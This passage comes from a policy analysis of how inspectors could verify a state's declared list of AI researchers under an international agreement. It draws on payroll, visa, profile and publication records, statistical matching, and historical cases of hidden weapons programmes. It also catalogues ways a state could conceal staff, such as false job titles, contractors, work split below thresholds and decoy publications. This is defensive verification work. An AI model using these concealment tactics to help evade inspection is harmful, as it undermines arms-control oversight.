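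HHS's *A Guide to the National Directory of New Hires* says the directory is open only to authorised people and bodies, for authorised purposes. Congress would probably have to change the law before foreign inspectors could search it.

Britain's system is faster. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax authority on or before payday, so a new engineer usually appears in its records within about a month of starting. These records are confidential too.

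Private payroll companies hold some of the same information. ADP processes the pay of about 26 million American workers, roughly a fifth of the private-sector workforce, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*. An inspector with access to ADP's files would not have to rely on a government database, but would still rely on what the employer had told ADP.

### Social insurance and company registries

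Chinese company records often show how many employees a company has enrolled in social insurance. In January 2025 the contractor Exovera compiled a profile of the AI developer DeepSeek from Chinese public sources. The profile, *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), lists 4 insured employees at DeepSeek's Hangzhou company and 14 at its Beijing subsidiary. It puts DeepSeek's research and development staff at 139, while Scher and colleagues counted 199 contributors to the DeepSeek-V3 model.

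DeepSeek's total of 18 insured employees is more likely to mean that other companies employed many of the researchers than that DeepSeek invented most of its workforce. Two investment firms connected to DeepSeek's founder insured another 36 and 76 people, and more than 30 companies had links to DeepSeek, its founders or its investors. The four insured totals add up to 130, which is close to 139, but investment firms also employ traders and compliance officers. The totals may also have been old. Exovera gives no date for them, and both DeepSeek companies were less than two years old.

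Even a correct headcount can go out of date quickly. Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began a hiring drive in June 2026 to at least double the size of every department. If the drive succeeds within a year, a headcount taken at the start will be at most half the true number a year later.

British companies give their average number of employees in their annual accounts, which anyone can read online for free. A private company normally has nine months after its financial year ends to file them, so the figure can be more than a year out of date.

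These public totals contain no names. Social insurance agencies hold the names behind the Chinese totals, and a foreign inspector could see them only with the government's permission.

### Work visas

Before an American company sponsors a foreign engineer for an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, it must file an application about the job with the Department of Labor. The department publishes data from these applications every quarter. It released the data for the period up to 30 June 2026 on 14 August, about six weeks later, according to AILA's *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics* (2026).

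The files describe employers, places and jobs, and may contain data-entry errors, according to the Department of Labor's *Office of Foreign Labor Certification (OFLC) Case Disclosure Data*. They don't name the workers, and they exclude citizens and permanent residents, who don't need the visa. Many applications also never lead to a hire, as the anonymous jobs site lcajobs.pages.dev points out.

If US visa records showed that a developer had applied to fill 40 machine-learning jobs in a city where it had declared no staff, a Chinese inspector would have reason to ask about it. A fall in applications would be harder to interpret. In September 2025 the United States announced an additional $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, according to Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), so a company might file fewer applications without hiring fewer people.

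Immigration authorities have the names of workers who have applied for visas. Visa forms generally ask for the applicant's employer and occupation, even for a trip to a conference. The United States therefore has its own records of where many Chinese researchers worked when they applied to visit.

### Professional-network profiles

Data companies such as Revelio Labs and People Data Labs collect career profiles, mostly from public websites, then clean and sell them. Revelio has more than 1.1 billion profiles and updates its data every month, according to WRDS's *Revelio Labs*. Profiles often include details missing from payroll records, such as job titles, skills and past employers. A verification body could buy them without the declaring state's permission.

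Professional-network records are patchy even for American technology companies. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright, 2024) compared the number of People Data Labs profiles with the 2022 US headcounts of 32 companies. The profiles amounted to 52% of headcount on average, but only 42% at Microsoft, 29% at Apple, 24% at SpaceX and 8% at the company with the lowest figure. Former employees who never updated their profiles would inflate these percentages, so the share of current staff with an accurate profile may be lower still. Apple and SpaceX are secretive companies, and an even smaller share of a covert AI project's staff would presumably have profiles.

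Revelio Labs adjusts its totals to account for people without profiles, according to its *Methodologies*. If 90% of American engineers have a profile, Revelio counts each profile as 1.1 engineers. This is a reasonable way to estimate the size of a workforce, but it doesn't identify the missing engineers, so an inspector can't use it to find and interview them.

People also update their profiles late, especially after losing a job. Revelio uses past delays to predict how many recent moves have yet to appear, but this again gives a total, not a list of names. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) used Revelio data running to 2024 but ended its analysis in 2022, partly because coverage of job changes was worse after that.

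The biggest gap in professional-network data is China. Interface used Revelio's data on 616 million people to identify 1.6 million AI workers in 84 countries, but left out mainland China because too few people there use the platforms that supply the profiles. Revelio says it covers about 76% of the labour force in Hong Kong and 83% in Singapore, according to *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025), but those figures don't indicate its coverage in mainland cities such as Hangzhou. The OECD's *LinkedIn data* explains that the organisation generally includes a country only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its labour force.

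Chinese professionals have their own network, Maimai, which *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022) describes as China's LinkedIn. A foreign inspector would have to buy its data from a Chinese company, and the Chinese government could forbid the sale. If an agreement relied on professional-network profiles, China could therefore check an American declaration against a great many of them, while the United States could do little to check a Chinese declaration.

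### Who controls the records

| Record | Holder | Usual delay | Main gaps | Access for a foreign checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US new-hire reports | Government | About 20 days | Contractors, job titles | Would probably need a change in the law |
| US wage reports | Government | Up to 6 months | Contractors, some unverified names | Would probably need a change in the law |
| UK payroll reports | Tax authority | Up to a month or so | Most self-employed contractors | Needs the state's consent |
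| Chinese insured-staff totals | Company records | Unclear | Names, staff employed by affiliates | Available in early 2025 |
| US visa job data | Department of Labor | About 6 weeks after the quarter | Names, citizens, permanent residents | Public |
| Online profiles | Websites and data companies | Often months | People without profiles, most of China | On sale |

Payroll, insurance and visa records are the most complete, but the declaring state controls them. If State A wants to hide 100 engineers, it can list them as lecturers on a state university's payroll, or remove them from the copy of the tax file it gives inspectors. If it then compiles its declaration from that copy, the two will match.

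Agreement between a state's declaration and another record is evidence of honesty only if it is more likely when the state is honest than when it is cheating. Suppose an honest state's payroll records would agree with its declaration 95% of the time. If a cheating state could achieve the same rate by editing both the records and the declaration, inspectors would learn nothing from agreement. If they used a source the state can't edit, a cheating state might get agreement only 40% of the time. Agreement would then be about 2.4 times as likely from an honest state, which is modest evidence.

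A mismatch between a declared list of names and other records is informative even when the state controls those records, because the state could have removed it. Iraq's December 2002 list was unconvincing partly because it left out people Iraq had named in earlier declarations.

Forging payroll records is also difficult because an engineer's tax file has to match her pension, her bank statements and perhaps her mortgage application. The forgery would therefore involve clerks who might reveal it. An agreement could make forgery harder still by having the state deposit an encrypted copy of its payroll and insurance files with the verification body at the start. This would stop the state from rewriting those records, though it could still falsify later ones.

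Other countries' records are the best protection against this problem. If an engineer spent three years in California and then went home to China, the United States would have her wage and visa records, which China could not alter. The two governments could use private set intersection to compare names without exchanging whole lists. There may be many such people. Interface found that the share of AI workers in the United States who had trained in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025, and thinks some of these workers were returning to China.

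People who have never worked abroad may not appear in any foreign record. Exovera reports that DeepSeek's 139 researchers and developers included nobody who had come back from overseas. DeepSeek mostly hired recent graduates of Chinese universities, so American wage records would be of little use for checking its staff.

A state has only partial control over online profiles and published papers. It can tell its engineers to delete or rewrite their profiles, but it can't recall copies that a foreign data company has already sold. Likewise, it can stop new papers from appearing but can't withdraw every copy of the old ones.

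### Deciding whether two records describe the same person

Comparing a declaration with another file requires *record linkage*, which means deciding whether entries in two data sets refer to the same person. If both files included national identity numbers, a computer could do most of the matching in seconds. Online profiles don't include these numbers, so inspectors must rely on names, employers, places and dates.

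The first step is to put both files into the same format, because small differences can prevent a match. "WANG Wei", "Wei Wang" and "Wang, Wei" should become one surname and one given name, and "Redcliff Group Ltd." should become "Redcliff". *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) describes a test that added endings such as "Ltd." and "-Parent" to the names of 995 companies. Revelio's matching software found no match for 22.7% of them. An AI agent did better in a separate test of 100 companies, where 93% of its proposed matches were correct. Most of its mistakes were matches to the wrong company, typically a parent instead of its subsidiary. In a personnel check, the same mistake could list an engineer under the wrong laboratory.

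Next, the software narrows the search, because comparing all 1,400 declared people with all 70,000 profiles would produce 98 million pairs, nearly all of them obviously wrong. It can begin with pairs that share a surname. This would miss anyone whose surname was mistyped, so a second pass should look for pairs that share something else, such as an employer and a start month.

The software then scores each remaining pair using the standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969. For each field, the checker estimates *m*, the chance that two records agree if they describe the same person, and *u*, the chance that they agree if they describe different people. The pair gets log₂(*m*/*u*) points if the records agree on the field and log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) points, normally a negative number, if they disagree. Each point doubles the odds that the two people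 are the same.

The next table uses invented but plausible values for pairs that already share the surname Wang.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Points if they agree | Points if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | 95% | 1% | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Employer | 80% | 5% | +4.0 | −2.2 |
| City | 90% | 10% | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Start month | 70% | 2% | +5.1 | −1.7 |

A fictional engineer, 王维, was declared as starting at Redcliff in Hangzhou in February 2028. An online profile shows a Wei Wang at Redcliff in Hangzhou who started in April. The pair scores about 12 points, so this pattern of matches and mismatches is roughly 4,000 times as likely if the two are the same person as if they are different people. But if Wang is as common in the profile data as in the Chinese population, 70,000 profiles would include about 5,400 people called Wang. Even if one of them is certainly the engineer, the chance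 that it is this one is only about 44%. If the start months also matched, the score would be about 19 and the chance about 99%.

Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. Here the checker might accept pairs that score above 17, which have at least a 96% chance of being a correct match, and reject pairs that score below 9, which have less than a 9% chance. A person would examine the pairs in between, including this one, and might compare photographs or university degrees.

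Adding up the points assumes that the fields are independent, which they often aren't. For example, almost everyone at Redcliff's Hangzhou site lives in Hangzhou, so agreement on the city adds little once the employers match. A checker who ignored this would accept too many pairs and could miss an undeclared engineer whose name is similar to a declared one's. Wrongly rejecting a pair, on the other hand, makes a declared engineer look undeclared.

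### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a verification body screens 70,000 people, about as many as attend the top AI conferences, and 100 of them do covered work that their state has failed to declare. If the screening flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 69,900, it produces 80 true flags and about 350 false ones. Fewer than one flag in five is correct, despite the low rate of false flags, because people doing undeclared work are such a small share of those screened.

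A second source helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. Assume that it has the same accuracy.

| Rule | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80 | 350 | 19% | 20 |
| Both sources must flag the person | 64 | 2 | 97% | 36 |
| Either source is enough | 96 | 697 | 12% | 4 |

Requiring both sources almost eliminates false flags, but it also misses more than a third of the omitted people. Requiring both is probably still right when choosing which names to raise with a government, because 350 false accusations would discredit the verification body. Names that only one source flags could go on an internal list in case other evidence turns up.

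Independence is a strong assumption, because two data companies that copy the same LinkedIn page will repeat its mistakes, and a common name can cause false matches in every source. If half of the 350 false flags also appeared in the second source for reasons like these, requiring a flag from both sources would leave about 176 false flags, and only 27% of flags would be correct.

True flags can depend on each other too. A state can hide an engineer from both sources by taking her off the payroll and telling her to delete her profile, and 80% detection would then be far too optimistic. A source also can't flag people it has no record of, so if profiles covered the omitted people no better than Van Dijcke and colleagues found at Apple, they could flag at most 29 of the 100.

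The false-flag rate of 0.5% is also optimistic for some methods. Interface used a language model to sort people into three levels of AI expertise from their profiles. The model correctly classified 80 of 100 test profiles that people had classified by hand. That was accurate enough for comparing countries, but Interface warns that the method is less reliable for individuals. If a quarter of such errors made someone look like an undeclared engineer, the false-flag rate would be 5%. The screening would produce about 3,500 false flags, and one flag in 45 would be right.

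### Checking totals before names

A verification body can also compare totals, such as declared headcount against insured staff, wages or office space. This reveals no names, and individual errors partly cancel out. Berry, Maloney and Neumark found in *Missing Link* that LinkedIn data gave reasonably reliable estimates of workforces' racial, ethnic and gender make-up, even though they had to infer these traits from names and pictures.

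Totals such as floor area and wage bills are good for finding large discrepancies. An office of 6,000 square metres has room for about 600 people at 10 square metres each, so a company that declared 150 engineers there should be able to explain who uses the rest of the space. Wage bills are less helpful because pay in AI varies widely. A wage bill of $120 million could pay 300 engineers $400,000 each or 600 engineers $200,000 each.

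Estimates based on profiles are rougher still. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* compared Revelio's headcounts with those in companies' annual reports and found a correlation of 0.756, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a crude measure could produce a high correlation, because the companies varied enormously in size. For year-to-year growth, which is a harder test, the correlation was 0.576, so Revelio's figures accounted for only about a third of the variation.

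An official total for China's AI workforce would at least show whether its companies' combined declarations were plausible. Gehlhaus and colleagues found in 2022 that China published no such figure, only highly aggregated employment statistics.

Comparing totals can help identify which companies to screen, even though it can't identify the undeclared people. Suppose one company's insured-staff total is well above its declared headcount, and 50 of the 100 undeclared engineers are among its 2,000 employees. Screening only those employees, with the same accuracy as before, would give 40 true flags and about 10 false ones, so four in five flags would be correct. This works only if the hidden group is large enough to create a noticeable gap between the totals. A secret team of 30 would be 1.5% of the company's staff, and a gap that small could easily come from late paperwork.

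## Using publications and sampling to estimate how many names are missing

A verification body can compile a second list of names from papers, patents and public code and check whether they appear in the declaration. If neither list has influenced the other, it can also use the overlap between them to estimate how many covered people are on neither.

### What published work reveals

A research paper normally gives each author's employer, and the long contributor lists in AI companies' papers sometimes give roles as well. Patent applications name the inventors, but patent offices usually publish them 18 months after the first filing. Public code repositories provide information sooner, showing who made each change and when, sometimes with a work email address. However, many programmers use nicknames, and developers keep the code for their best models private.

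Scher notes that the IAEA systematically collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its safeguards, the checks meant to ensure that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2004, papers by Egyptian nuclear scientists led the agency to ask about experiments that Egypt had not reported. Scher thinks that analysts could monitor public AI research in the same way, and that people who defied a ban for ideological reasons might even publish their results. But a paper is weaker evidence about staff than about research, because the author may have left the laboratory by the time the paper appears.

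### Tracing DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tried to find out who had built DeepSeek's models. They collected the names on five papers the company had released since January 2024 and looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of researchers' publications, citations and institutions. They then used software to reconstruct each author's career and see who had moved between countries. In a June 2026 update published by the Hoover Institution, they added the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4.

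| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known institution | 201 (90%) | 271 (76%) |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Of these, ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

The number of authors grew by 60%, but the share with a known institution fell, and the catalogue had no career information for 85 people. In the first study, the ten authors who had a profile but no institution had published 4.4 works on average, so they were probably junior. If the same is true of the 85, the method works worst on new recruits, who are also the people most likely to be missing from an out-of-date declaration.

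An inspector would start with the 31 people named on every paper. Anyone named on all seven papers was also named on the first five, so these are presumably the same 31 people in both years. China's declaration should account for all of them, though some may have left, since a paper can credit people who no longer work at the company.

The author counts are inconsistent. Zegart and Johnston give a total of 223, but their breakdown by number of papers adds up to 222. The R1 paper lists 194 people and the website that hosted it lists 195, but only 190 appear on both lists. Two people appear twice in the V3 paper under different roles, which probably explains why Scher and colleagues counted 199 contributors and Zegart and Johnston counted 197.

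Of those 197, 30 worked only on data annotation and 17 only on business and compliance. The sample clause would probably exclude most of these 47 people. An inspector who compared the whole list with a declaration might therefore think that nearly a quarter of the names were missing, even though the state had followed the rules.

The most serious problem is mistaken identity, because OpenAlex has probably merged some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name. The US institutions in the authors' supposed careers include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, though he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. In May 2026 a user reported a similar error on OpenAlex's forum, saying that an author's record seemed to include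 the work of a biomedical researcher (Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*).

The figure of 49 people with American experience is therefore probably too high. Exovera's profile of DeepSeek, by contrast, found no returnees from overseas. Merged records would also make the staff look more experienced than they are. Zegart and Johnston found that the authors had published an average of 61 works each, and argued that the press was wrong to call them inexperienced, but some of those works may be by other people. The names on the papers are much better evidence than the career records linked to them.

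Leading companies differ in how many names they publish. DeepSeek was still naming authors in April 2026, and OpenAI named 265 on the safety report for its o1 model, but Anthropic and xAI publish too little for anyone to count their staff this way. The United States could therefore learn more about DeepSeek's staff from publications than China could about Anthropic's. The opposite is true of online profiles. A company can stop naming people at any time, and an agreement that used contributor lists as evidence would give it another reason to do so.

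### When researchers stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for articles on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, and concluded that they must be working on a bomb. The lack of papers was striking because a review article of January 1940 had cited nearly a hundred from the year since fission's discovery.

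Flyorov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, and then to Stalin, though it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. He was right about the Americans, who were withholding papers. A document described by APS News (2024) shows that the US Army was still preparing to relax its wartime restrictions in 1946. The German bomb project had not got very far, so he was less right about the Germans.

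The Soviet government also had better evidence than his inference. Its intelligence service had obtained a British report on the military use of atomic energy by October 1941, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history from the institute where Flyorov had worked. One of his letters did reach the official in charge of wartime science. On 28 September 1942, Stalin approved a resolution to resume uranium research, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*.

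Silence can have other causes even in a case like this. The Americans' failure to respond to a discovery Flyorov had helped make in 1940 also persuaded the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that the pact between Stalin and Hitler had given the Americans another reason not to reply.

In AI, the most common innocent reason for a researcher to stop publishing is company secrecy. A researcher who moves from a university to a company that keeps its methods secret may stop publishing at once, just as she would if she joined a secret government project. Others become managers, change subject, take parental leave or have a run of failed experiments. After a halt, inspectors could learn nothing from silence on banned topics, because researchers who obeyed the rules would also stop publishing on them.

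Flyorov noticed that a whole field had gone quiet, which is much easier than picking out individuals. There appears to be no published test of whether analysts can identify AI researchers who have joined secret projects by looking for those who have stopped publishing. A rough calculation suggests it would be hard. Suppose 10,000 researchers publish regularly, 1,000 of them stop in a year for ordinary reasons, and a secret project recruits another 50, who also all stop. Only about one in 21 of the researchers who stopped would be working on the project.

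The declarations could narrow the search. If 700 of the 1,000 had joined companies that had declared them, inspectors would have 350 people left to investigate, one in seven of whom would be on the secret project. Inspectors could also look for several co-authors who stopped publishing at the same time. A careful state could defeat both methods by having its recruits keep publishing harmless papers.

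Intelligence agencies had a similar problem at the end of the Second World War, when they tried to find out which German specialists the Soviet Union had recruited for atomic work. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, the Soviets were hiring many hundreds of German and Austrian scientists and technicians for all sorts of programmes. By the end of the year, it was clear that the Soviets had hired well over a hundred technicians for atomic work.

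### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If a fifth of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works on lists of people.

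Suppose a state declares 4,000 people. Inspectors independently find 1,000 covered people from papers, code and other sources, and 800 of them are on the declaration. If those 1,000 are typical, the state has declared about 80% of all its covered people. Since 4,000 is 80% of 5,000, about 1,000 people are missing from the declaration.

In general, let *N* be the true number of covered people, *D* the number declared, *F* the number found and *B* the number on both lists. The declared share of the people found should be about the same as the declared share of everyone, so *B*/*F* = *D*/*N*. Rearranging gives

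*N* = *D* × *F* / *B* = 4,000 × 1,000 / 800 = 5,000

| | Found by inspectors | Not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Not declared | 200 | 800 (estimated) | 1,000 (estimated) |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 (estimated) | 5,000 (estimated) |

Inspectors would have names for only 200 of the 1,000 missing people. Using the usual 95% range, chance alone could make the estimate about 140 too high or too low. This calculation can't be done with Iraq's list of 400 names and the inspectors' list of 3,500, because Blix never said how many people were on both.

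The method assumes that both lists describe the same group of people at the same time. Suppose a state has 4,000 covered people and has declared them all, but inspectors take their 1,000 names from papers a year old, and 200 of those people have since left the field. If the declaration doesn't include former staff, only 800 names will match. The formula will again give 5,000, and inspectors will wrongly accuse the state of hiding 1,000 people. They would make the same error if they counted data annotators who don't belong on the declaration.

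The estimate also depends on inspectors matching names correctly. In the original example, if different spellings caused them to miss 40 of the 800 matches, the estimate would rise to about 5,260. Each missed match adds six or seven people who don't exist, so inspectors should settle doubtful matches before calculating the estimate.

Another assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. The two author lists for DeepSeek's R1 model clearly violate it, since both came from the same company. The lists have 194 and 195 names, with 190 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 199 authors, which is also the number of different names on the two lists combined. Anyone DeepSeek left off both lists would not affect this estimate, so it doesn't show that nobody is missing.

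A state could exploit this by reading the same papers as the inspectors and declaring everyone named in them. All 1,000 names would match, and the formula would give a total of 4,000, so nobody would appear to be missing. Inspectors therefore need some sources that the state can't easily predict, such as records from other countries, and they shouldn't reveal which names they have before the declaration arrives.

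Some people are more visible than others, which can mislead inspectors even if the state isn't trying to. Suppose a state has 6,000 covered people, of whom 2,000 are researchers who often publish and 4,000 are engineers who rarely do. It declares 1,800 of the researchers and 2,200 of the engineers. Inspectors find 800 researchers, 720 of them declared, and 200 engineers, 110 of them declared. If they group everyone together, they will estimate a total of about 4,800, but if they calculate separately for each group, they will get the correct totals of 2,000 and 4,000. Inspectors could separate the groups using the role categories in each entry.

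Separate calculations can't help with people who have no chance of being on either list. Suppose the state in the first example also has a secret project with 500 staff who are not on the declaration, have never published and appear in none of the inspectors' other sources. The true total is now 5,500, and 1,500 people are missing. But the state has still declared 4,000 people and inspectors have found 1,000, with 800 on both lists, so the estimate remains 5,000. The estimate would be the same if the project had 5,000 staff. A third list would help only if some of the project's people were on it.

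The result is therefore best treated as a rough minimum, and only after inspectors have removed people who have left or were never covered. A large gap would be a good reason to ask the state for an explanation, but a small one would show only that the state had declared most of the people inspectors could find.

### Sampling people at a site

Visiting a sample of people from the declaration tests only whether its entries are correct. To check for missing names at a known site, inspectors have to start with the people there. They could stop workers at random as they arrive, ask for their names or agreement numbers, and check whether each covered person is on the declaration.

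Suppose 2% of the covered people at a site are undeclared. A randomly chosen person then has a 98% chance of being declared, so the chance that all 150 people in a random sample are declared is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%. Inspectors would therefore find at least one undeclared person about 95% of the time. Their chances are better at a small site, where the same sample covers a larger share of the staff. If the site had 300 covered people and six were undeclared, a sample of 150 would include at least one of the six 98.5% of the time.

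| Undeclared share of covered people | People to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a large site. The number of checks needed to detect an omission is roughly three divided by the undeclared share, so inspectors need about 30 checks if a state leaves out one engineer in ten and about 3,000 if it leaves out one in a thousand. If they check 150 people and find no omissions, they can be fairly confident that the share is below about 2%, but at a site with 1,000 covered staff that could still mean nearly 20 people. If they find three omissions, their best estimate is 2%, although the true share could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%.

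Only covered people count towards the 150. If half of the 150 people inspectors stop are cleaners, caterers and other staff who don't belong on the declaration, the sample includes only 75 covered people, and the chance of finding an omission falls to 78%. Inspectors would need to keep going until they had checked 150 covered people.

Inspectors also need to choose whom to check and arrive at short notice. If the manager sends three-quarters of the undeclared staff home before the visit, their share falls from 2% to about 0.5%, and a check of 150 people has only a 53% chance of finding at least one. If he sends them all home, the check will find none. A check at the door would also miss staff who work remotely, so inspectors should sample the accounts that have recently used the training systems as well.

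None of this reveals anything about a site that inspectors don't know exists. Suppose a state has ten declared sites with perfect records and a hidden eleventh site with 300 staff. A sample taken at the declared sites can't include anyone from the hidden one, so checking everyone at all ten and finding no omissions would be no better evidence against a hidden site than checking only 150 people and finding none.

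To meet any of the hidden staff, inspectors would have to sample a wider group that included them. If the 300 were among 70,000 AI researchers and engineers, inspectors would need to interview about 700 people at random for a 95% chance of meeting one. Even then, they might not recognise that person, who could say that she worked for a bank. They would do better to wait for a lead from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, provided the agreement let them follow it up. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, though no state has ever done so.

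## How a state could leave people off the list, and what signs that leaves

Inspectors can recognise leads about hidden staff more easily if they know how states have hidden people before. A state can arrange someone's job so that she falls outside the agreement's definition of a covered person, or it can breach the agreement by concealing her. A person left out through the definition usually works openly at a known company, which has records of what she does, while a concealed person may not appear in any record that inspectors can reach.

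### Exploiting the definition

A developer could call a training engineer a product manager, employ her through a contractor or subsidiary, or divide a project among teams that each stay below a computing threshold. The sample clause blocks some of this because it applies regardless of job title and covers contractors. Hiding staff in these ways also leaves traces in company records. An engineer declared as customer support who edits training code every day leaves a record of each edit. Contractors send invoices, and subsidiaries have their own payrolls.

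Work divided among small groups is harder to detect. Scher considers clusters of fewer than about eight H100 chips effectively undetectable, and a few people can do useful research on a cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so anyone trying to build a frontier model would eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Scher expects violators to be tempted to run these tests on monitored clusters, and wants inspectors to review the training code there for new methods.

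A personnel declaration would make that review more useful. If a company starts using an unpublished training method, someone on its list should be able to explain how they came up with it. If nobody can, the state may have left the inventor off the list. An unexplained improvement in the company's models could also be a sign that someone is missing, though Scher warns that researchers can't yet predict well how a change in training affects what a model can do.

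A state could also keep people out of covered work until it needed them. Alibek (1998) told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* that the Soviet biological weapons programme had "mobilization capacities", facilities that did other work in peacetime but could quickly start making weapons if war was near. A list of people currently making weapons would have left out the staff of these facilities. The AI equivalent might be a state bank whose machine-learning department had far more chips and expertise than banking requires. The sample clause wouldn't cover anyone there, so inspectors would have to notice that the staff and computing didn't suit the bank's business.

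### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid many of its biological weapons scientists by giving them real jobs at civilian organisations. It expanded its weapons programme after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had five military facilities, and nearly 50 institutes and factories also took part under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

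Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, said he was responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that the whole programme involved more than 60,000 people. These figures are uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007) reports that he told American intelligence agencies of at least 30,000 scientists, a much bigger claim than 30,000 employees of all kinds. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected earlier, described several thousand scientists and technicians (Wright, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, 2001). Even this lower figure is roughly as large as the estimated technical staff of today's top AI companies.

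The Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological weapons programme secret for about 17 years, until Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. An earlier sign came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby, but a Russian general was still denying the cause in 1998. When American and British teams inspected some civilian sites in 1991, the Soviets hid the evidence as best they could, according to Alibek, who defected the following year. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. According to a US government report that Alibek quotes, Russia's declaration that year was incomplete and misleading in certain areas.

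A staff list alone would not have exposed Biopreparat. A declaration that a microbiologist worked at one of its institutes would have matched the payroll, and only the stated purpose of her work would have been false. Inspectors could have discovered this only by seeing the laboratory or persuading someone inside it to talk.

The people who have talked about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from its civilian side. The documents remain classified, and none of the military officers and officials who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny its existence or purpose, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, although military scientists let some details slip while working or relaxing with them.

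### Petrochemical 3 and the Manhattan Project

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme under the cover name Petrochemical 3. The secret effort to enrich uranium began after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and it came to employ several thousand people. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s, while secret work continued in other buildings there. Iraq kept the programme secret for most of a decade, until it lost the 1991 war and had to let in inspectors with much wider powers.

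The US Army's Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. When President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said that the project had employed 125,000 people at its peak and that few of the workers knew what they had been producing. Truman had been vice-president since January but learned the details only after he became president in April. If someone had asked him in March to certify a list of American weapons scientists, he could in good faith have signed one that left out the entire project.

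The project recruited physicists from universities, and they stopped publishing, as Flyorov noticed. According to a well-known story, the science-fiction editor John W. Campbell also noticed that a surprising number of his subscribers had changed their address to the same post-office box in Santa Fe, New Mexico, which served the Los Alamos laboratory. But many workers would never have been on a list of nuclear experts. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, young women, many just out of high school, operated the machines that separated uranium.

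The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public for three years, but the Soviet government learned of it during that time from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos. The spying matters more for an AI agreement, because a rival intelligence agency could learn of a secret AI project long before any newspaper did. The agency might not want to reveal how it knew, however.

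### Traces and checks

The table lists the signs that each way of leaving people off tends to produce.

| How people are left off | Usual trace | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading job title | Permissions and code changes that don't fit the job | Access logs |
| Contractor or subsidiary | Invoices, extra staff at related companies | Payroll and company records |
| Work split below a threshold | Shared owners and staff, larger tests later | Chip rental records, review of training code |
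| Another employer's books | Pay, skills or computing that don't suit the employer | Site visits, private interviews |
| Undeclared project | Groups of unexplained departures, new housing, heavy power use, travel limits | Whistleblowers, intelligence, satellite images |
| Recruitment before the baseline | Old papers, tax and visa records | Contributor lists from before the negotiations |
| People never visible in the field | Graduates with no known employer, often nothing | Whistleblowers, searches for hidden chips |

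To catch people recruited into secret projects before the baseline date, the agreement needs a broader definition of who must be declared, as well as a check. Suppose negotiations begin in early 2027, the baseline is dated 1 January 2029, and an engineer moves to a secret project in autumn 2027. The sample clause covers only the twelve months before the baseline, so her old job would not put her on the list, and no change notice would report that she had left that job. The baseline should therefore include everyone who has done covered work at any time since a date before negotiations began.

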